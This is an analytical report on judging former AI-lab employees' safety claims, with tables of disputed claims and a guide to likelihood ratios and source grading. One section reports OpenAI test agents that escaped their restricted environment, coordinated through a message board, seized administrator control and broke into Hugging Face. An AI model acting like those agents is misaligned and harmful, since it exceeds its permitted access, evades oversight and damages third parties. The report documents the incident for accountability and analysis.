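Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Murati now runs a competing AI company, but she was in a position to know what Altman told her. Tasha McCauley, a former director, also accused him of misleading people about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Altman testified that he had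 not been trying to deceive the board.

Neither woman's testimony, as reported, establishes that OpenAI released a model without a review. That stronger claim came from Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, who asked an expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo unreviewed. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct, but it was not his role to decide whether it had happened. Readers who see only his answer could easily mistake the lawyer's assumption for a finding. Murati's claim remains unresolved, though the legal team's advice and the safety board's records would settle it.

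### David Robinson and the missed warnings

David Robinson argued in October 2026 that a company learning by trial and error is guaranteed to fail from time to time. OpenAI had published some relevant evidence on 26 August in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They were supposed to have no access to the open internet but could download software through an internal server.

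| Date in 2026 | Warning or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent leaving messages for others on the server, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced this to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the server's failure, and staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known routes |
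| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents found another way out and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July |

OpenAI admits that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp that the agents had built a message board, or why it mattered. Yet an internal team had seen an agent using the board around 26 May, and responders had connected the 27 June alert to it. A former employee might be able to explain why those leaders still didn't understand this more than a week after the alert.

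Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had not yet discovered that its own agents were the attackers. Forlini also notes that the report leaves out the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents.

The events of early July fit Robinson's description well. OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found, restarted the tests within two days, and then learned that the agents could find another. But Robinson published his essay more than five weeks after the report, so he was interpreting a known failure rather than predicting it. One failure also can't show that the method guarantees more.

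OpenAI has a partial defence, because it had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. Warnings also look clearer in hindsight, so a reviewer trying to judge the on-call staff fairly would want to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless that summer.

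The New York Times reported that two employees warned executives about poor monitoring. That report is more specific than Robinson's claim and would be worth following up. OpenAI does not identify the internal team that noticed the problem in May. If the two employees were on that team, their warning and the technical report describe the same missed chance, but if they weren't, the company may have missed another one.

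### Claims that failed or went too far

The clearest failure was Musk's claim about his donations to OpenAI. He co-founded the organisation and was a director until he left in 2018, so he is a former insider but not a typical former employee. In 2023 he wrote on social media that he had donated $100 million. When he testified, OpenAI's lawyer confronted him with his own earlier deposition, in which he put the figure at $38 million. "I was mistaken," he said. The claim was not about safety, but it shows how quickly checking the record can correct an error by someone who was closely involved.

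Musk also knew little about OpenAI's recent safety work. Asked whether he knew what a "safety card" was, apparently a reference to the safety reports that developers publish with their models, he replied, "Why a card?" Asked whether he had looked at OpenAI's public safety documents, he said he didn't think they were credible. He agreed that a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk and that xAI has the same problem.

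Other claims went beyond the evidence. Jacob Coxon was right that some of his colleagues fear AI could kill everyone, but his date of 2030 made the danger sound more immediate than Evan Hubinger's longer-range estimate supports.

The twelve former employees who filed the court brief in April 2025 warned of what would follow if OpenAI's nonprofit lost control of the business. The next month, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed the restructuring on that basis in October. The nonprofit thus kept formal control, though Musk's side maintained at trial that it had lost out to the business. The brief's warning was conditional, so this outcome doesn't disprove it, and public opposition may have helped to change the plan. But the brief is not evidence that the nonprofit lost control.

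Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, and *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) took its headline from that estimate. No one has properly checked it. Kolter's figure of 200 doesn't refute it, because he was speaking almost two years later and counted everyone who worked on safety, including people who worked on guardrails for existing products. A fair test would need lists of the AGI safety staff at the start and end of the period Kokotajlo described, with the same definition used for both.

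None of the specific claims about safety practice discussed here has turned out to be fabricated, but companies rarely publish the records that could expose a fabrication. OpenAI responded to Aschenbrenner by saying it disagreed with his description of its security, which didn't help readers determine who was right.

### The record so far

| Claim | Speaker's basis | First reply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
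| OpenAI could cancel vested equity | Exit documents | Altman said he had not known | Confirmed |
| Bing used GPT-4 in India before the safety board reviewed it | Second-hand | Microsoft denied it | Confirmed |
| OpenAI closed its long-term safety teams (Campbell) | First-hand for her own team | OpenAI pointed to its other safety staff | Confirmed, but one date needs checking |
| Superalignment did not get the computing power it was promised | First-hand | Altman did not address it | Partly confirmed |
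| OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's safety tests | Unnamed insiders | OpenAI denied cutting corners | Partly confirmed; adequacy disputed |
| OpenAI's security was weak in 2023 (Aschenbrenner) | First-hand | OpenAI disagreed | Partly confirmed |
| Trial and error guarantees failures (Robinson) | Judgement | OpenAI said it keeps strengthening safety | One example fits; general claim unresolved |
| OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner over his memo | First-hand | OpenAI denied it | Unresolved |
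| Altman misstated legal advice about a safety review (Murati) | First-hand | Altman denied trying to deceive the board | Unresolved |
| Nearly half of AGI safety staff had left by August 2024 | Partly second-hand | No comment | Unresolved |
| Musk donated $100 million to OpenAI | First-hand | OpenAI's lawyer challenged it in court | Contradicted |

A reviewer can't judge a claim's accuracy only by whether the source had firsthand knowledge. Kokotajlo had only heard about the tests in India, yet his claim is among the best confirmed, while Musk got the size of his own donations wrong. A reviewer also can't dismiss an account just because the company has rejected it, since Microsoft's specific, official denial was false.

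A success rate calculated from the table would be misleading, because the table includes only claims that attracted attention and, in most cases, had some evidence come out. As a hypothetical example, suppose former employees make 100 checkable claims and 60 are true. Evidence emerges for 20% of the true claims, through leaks and admissions, but for only 5% of the false ones, because disproving them usually means releasing private records. The public would see about 12 confirmed claims and 2 contradicted ones, a success rate of about 86%. If only 30 of the 100 claims were true, the public would see about 6 confirmed and 3 or 4 contradicted, and the rate would still be about 63%.

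The bias could also be in the opposite direction. A company can quickly publish a record that clears it and keep an embarrassing one private, so true claims may stay unresolved longer than false ones. Nobody knows which effect is stronger. Almost all the cases concern OpenAI, so they provide very little evidence about how reliable former employees of Anthropic or Google DeepMind would be.

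## Giving an account its weight and reporting it

Without a general accuracy rate for former employees, a reviewer has to weigh each claim separately. As an invented example, suppose a tester who worked on a frontier developer's safety team until June 2024 describes a launch that May:

> "We finished the biology tests two days after the executives had decided to launch. Security objected too, and nobody listened. It was reckless, and they'll do the same with the next model."

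### From an account to a weighed claim

The reviewer should first split the account into claims that could be true or false separately. The tester's first sentence gives both the date when the tests ended and the date when the executives decided, and she may be right about only one of them.

Each claim then needs a label for the type of claim it is, and a note of how and when the source learned it and of any interest that affects it. These can differ between claims in the same account. The tester ran the biology tests herself, for example, but knows about the security team only from a friend.

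| Claim | Kind | How she knows | Relevant interest | Record to expect if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The biology tests ended on 9 May | First-hand observation | She ran them | If her team was slow, she may prefer to blame the executives | A system log with the last run on 9 May |
| Executives decided on 7 May to launch | First-hand observation | The head of product told her that day | The same | An approval email or minutes dated 7 May |
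| The security team objected | Second-hand report | A friend on that team told her in June | She wants to protect the friend | A ticket or message recording the objection |
| The launch was reckless | Judgement | Her own opinion | She now works for a rival | None that could settle it |
| The company will do it again | Forecast | Her access ended in June 2024 | She now works for a rival | None until the next launch |

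A reviewer who fills in the last column before asking the developer for anything, writing down which dates would support the claim and which would count against it, is less likely to read an unclear log as confirmation. The reviewer should ask the tester which run she means before anyone opens the log, because an entry on 9 May might be a repeat of a test that the model had already passed on 5 May.

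Homewood and colleagues rate system logs as highly confidential, and approval emails and board minutes as moderately confidential. The developer may therefore refuse to hand over whole documents, but the reviewer can ask for just the dates.

The developer should receive the claims in writing, with enough detail and time to check them. The tester should see the wording first in case it identifies her. It is best to ask the developer for facts, such as "On what date did the last biology test end, and on what date did executives approve the launch?" A question like "Do you accept that testing was rushed?" invites a denial that nobody can check.

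Suppose the developer replies that the decision of 7 May was conditional on the remaining results. Both of the tester's dates could still be right, but they would no longer show that the executives ignored the tests. The reviewer should then ask her whether anyone mentioned a condition at the time.

Finally, the reviewer states how much weight the claim deserves and what evidence would change that. For the test dates, the reviewer might write, "The claim is plausible, based on one first-hand account. The test log and the approval email would probably settle it."

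### Grading with letters and numbers

Intelligence services can grade what people tell them using the Admiralty system, which assigns a letter to the source and a number to the information. British naval intelligence developed the system during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
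| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

A C2 report, for example, comes from a fairly reliable source and is probably true. Grading the source and the claim separately lets a reviewer record a well-supported claim from an unreliable person, or an improbable one from a trusted person.

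People interpret these labels very differently, though. In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) asked 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course to translate the labels into probabilities. When told only that a source was "not usually reliable", the captains put the chance that its report was true at anywhere from 15% to 70%. For "possibly true" information, their answers ranged from 40% to 80%.

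Raters also tend to let one grade determine the other. When Samet gave the captains one grade and asked how likely each value of the other grade was, 27 of the 37 treated the two as linked, and on average they thought a matching grade most likely. Afterwards, 24 captains said they couldn't judge the two independently, although the Army's manual required it. In an earlier Army exercise, 87% of the ratings were matching pairs such as A1 or C3, and B2 alone made up 74%. *From Unreliable Sources*, a philosophical critique of intelligence analysis, cites one explanation for B2's popularity, which is that it makes the information look valuable without making the rater look overconfident.

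Some matching between the two grades is reasonable, because what reliable people report is more often true. But if raters derive one grade from the other, the second grade adds no information.

A newer experiment is less damaging to the system. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) showed graded reports to 74 intelligence analysts. When judging how trustworthy the information was, the analysts gave more weight to the letter than to the number, even though the letter describes the source. But the experiment did not confirm an earlier finding that people judge mismatched grades, such as A5, less consistently than matching ones.

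A more basic problem with the Admiralty system is that nearly all former employees would get an F. NATO's standard bases the letter on a source's past reports, and most former employees have never given a reviewer information before. *From Unreliable Sources* also criticises the system for listing two grades without combining them. A reader who sees "F3" beside the tester's claim can't tell how probable the claim is.

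### How a likelihood ratio works

Likelihood ratios come with a rule for combining evidence. The rule uses odds, which are another way to write a probability. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true, it has a 70% chance of being false, so the odds in its favour are 30 ÷ 70, or about 0.43. The odds before a new piece of evidence are the prior odds, and the odds after it are the posterior odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

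As in the earlier comparison of people with and without a grievance, the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 makes the claim more probable, a ratio below 1 makes it less probable, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves its probability unchanged. The probability of a claim is its odds divided by one plus its odds.

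### The late tests as a worked example

The tester claims that the biology tests ended after the executives had decided to launch. Suppose the reviewer has records of ten earlier launches by the same developer, and the tests ended too late in three of them. Before hearing from the tester, the reviewer puts the chance that the tests ended too late this time at 30%.

If the claim is true, someone in her position might tell a reviewer so 40% of the time, since many people would rather not talk. If it is false, she might still say it 10% of the time, perhaps 5% because she misremembered a date, 3% because she mistook a provisional decision for the final one, and 2% because she made it up. The likelihood ratio is 40 ÷ 10, or 4.

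Posterior odds: 0.43 × 4 ≈ 1.71

Probability: 1.71 ÷ 2.71 ≈ 63%

Suppose 1,000 launches include 300 with late tests. Testers would correctly report late tests at 120 of those 300 and wrongly report them at 70 of the other 700. Of the 190 reports, 120 (63%) would be true.

Listing the ways she could be wrong also helps the reviewer decide what to check. If she can lawfully show a message she wrote that week giving both dates, she is very unlikely to have misremembered one. Removing that 5% doubles the ratio to 8 and raises the probability to 77%.

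Suppose a launch manager from another department then makes the same claim. She saw the dates herself and has never spoken to the tester. The reviewer estimates that she would say this 45% of the time if it were true and 15% if it were false, which is a ratio of 3. Her account raises the probability from 63% to 84%.

The probability would rise much less if the second person were a teammate of the tester who was on leave that week and mostly repeats what she told him. He would be likely to repeat her claim whether or not it was true, perhaps 65% of the time if it was true and 50% if it was false. The ratio of those figures is only 1.3, so the probability would rise to 69%.

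The developer then issues a denial. If it would always deny a false claim and would deny a true one nine times in ten, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 and barely changes the probability that the claim is true. The table shows each result and how it changes if the reviewer trusts the tester less and gives her account a ratio of 2.

| Evidence | Tester's ratio is 4 | After the denial | Tester's ratio is 2 | After the denial |
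|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester alone | 63% | 61% | 46% | 44% |
| Tester and launch manager | 84% | 82% | 72% | 70% |
| Tester and teammate | 69% | 67% | 53% | 50% |

A denial that is riskier to make falsely would count for more. Homewood and colleagues include written representations (signed statements of fact, usually from management) among the evidence a reviewer can use. Suppose there is a 90% chance that executives would sign a statement that the tests ended first if that were true, but only a 30% chance if it were false. The ratio is then one third, and a signed statement would reduce the 63% to 36%.

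### Are these numbers too precise?

Every number in the example is a guess, and multiplying guesses does not make them more accurate. Many readers would take "63%" in a report for a measurement.

That is a good reason to keep such figures out of the report, but they are still useful in the reviewer's notes. "Fairly reliable" is also a guess, and it hides how much people disagree about what it means. *From Unreliable Sources* argues that precise values are unnecessary when the evidence is far more probable under one explanation than under the other. The tester's account alone isn't strong enough for that. The probability that her claim is true is 46% or 63%, depending on her ratio, so the reviewer can't say that it is more likely true than false. Adding the launch manager's account raises the probability to 72% or 84%, and "probably true" is fair in either case.

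In the example, whether the second person has independent knowledge changes the result by 15 to 19 points, while the denial changes it by no more than three. The reviewer should therefore spend more time finding out how the second person got their information than studying the wording of the denial.

Ideally, two or three people would estimate the ratios separately and write them down before calculating anything, because people are tempted to adjust the inputs until they get the answer they expect. If one gives the tester a 2 and another an 8, they should find out why before going on.

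The report can then give the conclusion in words, with the evidence and the starting assumption. Readers need the starting assumption because they may not share it. If the tester's word is the only evidence and its ratio is 4, someone who began at 10% would reach only 31%, while someone who began at 50% would reach 80%.

### Finding out whether accounts are independent

Two former employees are independent witnesses if neither got the information from the other and they did not both get it from the same person or document. People from the same team can be independent, as when two testers each watched the biology tests overrun. The testers have probably talked about it since and may have filled gaps in their memories with each other's accounts, so the reviewer should interview them separately, ask how they learned each fact, and not tell either what the other said.

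Former colleagues often read each other's drafts before publishing. If two accounts contain the same mistake, such as a wrong launch date, that suggests one person copied the other or both copied someone else. An unusual phrase in both can suggest the same. Shared accurate details are weaker evidence of copying, because two people who saw the same event might both get them right.

A joint letter with twelve signatures may contain the first-hand knowledge of only one or two people. Each signatory may have seen one of the events it describes and trusted the others about the rest. The reviewer can ask each signatory which sentences they can vouch for from their own experience.

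Press reports can also make one source look like several, because two newspapers may have interviewed the same unnamed person. A former employee may remember a detail she read in an article as something she saw at work. The reviewer can ask whether she spoke to the reporters and when she first read the story. Notes she made before the story was published are much better evidence than anything she first mentioned afterwards.

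Two witnesses can be independent even if one spoke up because of the other. *From Unreliable Sources* distinguishes between prompting someone to speak and giving them information. If the launch manager contacts the reviewer because she heard that the tester had, her account is independent as long as she did not know what the tester said.

People may also agree because they want the same thing. *From Unreliable Sources* gives the example of Iraqi opposition sources who told Western intelligence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Their interests made them likely to say so even if they shared no source of information. Similarly, five former employees who all joined the same rival might agree that their old employer is careless, and five who still own its shares might agree that it is careful.

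Agreement between witnesses is stronger evidence when the answer is hard to guess. If two strangers separately give the same seven-digit number, the probability that they did so by chance is one in ten million. With a yes-or-no question on which either answer is equally likely, seven more witnesses would have to agree with the first to bring the probability of chance agreement below 1%. It is therefore better to ask the launch manager "What was still unfinished when the executives decided?" than "Were the tests late?" If she names the same test as the tester, coincidence is a much less likely explanation.

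### Writing up the account

If the tester wants to remain anonymous, the report should still describe her role, when she had access, how she knows what she claims and any important interest she has, because "a person familiar with the matter" gives readers almost none of this information. The report should also make clear whether the reviewer knows who she is and has confirmed her job.

A precise description could identify an anonymous source. If only three people ran biology tests, "a former biology tester" narrows the search to three. The reviewer should count how many people fit the description and broaden it if there are too few, perhaps to "a former member of the safety team". The broader description must still be true, so the reviewer should not invent a different job for her. She should read the description before publication, because she may notice a clue that an outsider would miss.

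The report should put the developer's reply next to the claim it answers. A short reply should appear in full. If the reply is long, the report should include the direct answer and any reason given, with the full text in an appendix. If the reply doesn't address the claim, the report should point this out. For example, "We follow our safety framework" is not a denial that the tests ended on 9 May. If the developer doesn't reply, the report should include how long it had to answer.

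An entry for the tester's main claim might read:

> A former member of the safety team said that biology tests for the May 2024 launch ended two days after executives decided to launch. She had direct access to the test results, left in 2024 and now works for a competitor. The reviewer confirmed her role and dates. The developer says the decision was conditional on the remaining results, but did not provide the test log or the approval email. The reviewer found no second witness and could not verify her claim.

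The reviewer should use a claim only as a lead to better evidence, and not rely on it in the findings, if she can't confirm who made it or can't put it to the developer without exposing the speaker. The same applies to most second-hand reports. *From Unreliable Sources* recommends multiplying the reliability of each step in a chain, so two steps with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 give 0.45.

The tester's story about the security team is a lead of this kind. The reviewer could use it to decide whom to interview and which tickets to request. If a written objection turns up, the report can cite it and leave out the tester and her friend, which also protects them.

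No safety claim should pass or fail on one uncorroborated account. If a reviewer failed a developer whenever a former employee's allegation had an estimated 63% chance of being true, and the estimates were sound, 37 in every 100 of those verdicts would be wrong. One satisfied former employee's account is also not enough reason to pass a developer.

A detailed account still needs a second source. Before the Iraq war, an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball gave German intelligence an elaborate account of mobile weapons laboratories. No independent witness supported it, but German and American security services believed him, partly because his account was so detailed.

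Reviewers can also report, as Homewood and colleagues suggest, that they don't have enough information to determine whether the company complied. That is the right finding when they have one credible critic's account and no records. Readers should not treat this finding as a pass. The developer made the safety claim and has the logs that could support it, so the claim remains unproven if the developer withholds them.

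### Common errors and how to spot them

Many errors are visible in the wording of a finished report.

| Error | How it appears in the report | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the whole account one grade | "The reviewer found her credible" | Weigh each claim separately |
| Presenting an opinion as a fact | "She revealed that testing was inadequate" | "She said that testing took a week, which she considered too short" |
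| Treating an old practice as current | "The company launches before tests end" | Name the launch and its date |
| Counting people who share one source | "Five former employees confirmed it" | "One person saw it, and four others heard about it from her" |
| Treating a denial as proof | "The company has shown this to be false", with no record cited | Describe the denial and any evidence the company supplied |
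| Treating missing evidence as favourable | "The review found no late tests", although nobody saw the logs | "The developer did not provide the logs" |
| Examining only the critics' motives | The report lists shares and new jobs for critics but not for admirers | Give the same details for both |

Reports can misstate what a likelihood ratio means. A ratio of four for the tester's evidence means that she would be four times as likely to say this if it were true as if it were false. It does not mean that the claim is four times as likely to be true as false. With a prior of 30%, the claim is only about 1.7 times as likely to be true as false.

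The Forensic Science Service (2006), a British forensic laboratory, explained the ratio with a weather example. If the chance of rain is 80% after a cloudy morning and 20% after a sunny one, rain is four times as likely if the morning was cloudy. But in a place where only one morning in 20 is cloudy and the rest are sunny, 17% of rainy days would have started with cloud. The laboratory advised always including the word "if" when explaining a ratio.

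Even experts make this mistake. *how experts misrepresent likelihood* (2017), a post on a forensic science blog, quotes Michael Krawczak's testimony at a Massachusetts hearing about which twin was the source of some DNA. He said the ratio shows how much more likely one hypothesis is than the other, given the data. The post points out that this is correct only if the two hypotheses were equally likely before considering the data.

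Lawyers call a closely related mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) recommends that forensic experts avoid it by reporting likelihood ratios rather than posterior probabilities. A reviewer who follows this advice should write the ratio out as a full sentence, such as "This account is four times as likely if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false", because many readers who see only "likelihood ratio: 4" will assume that the claim is 80% likely to be true.
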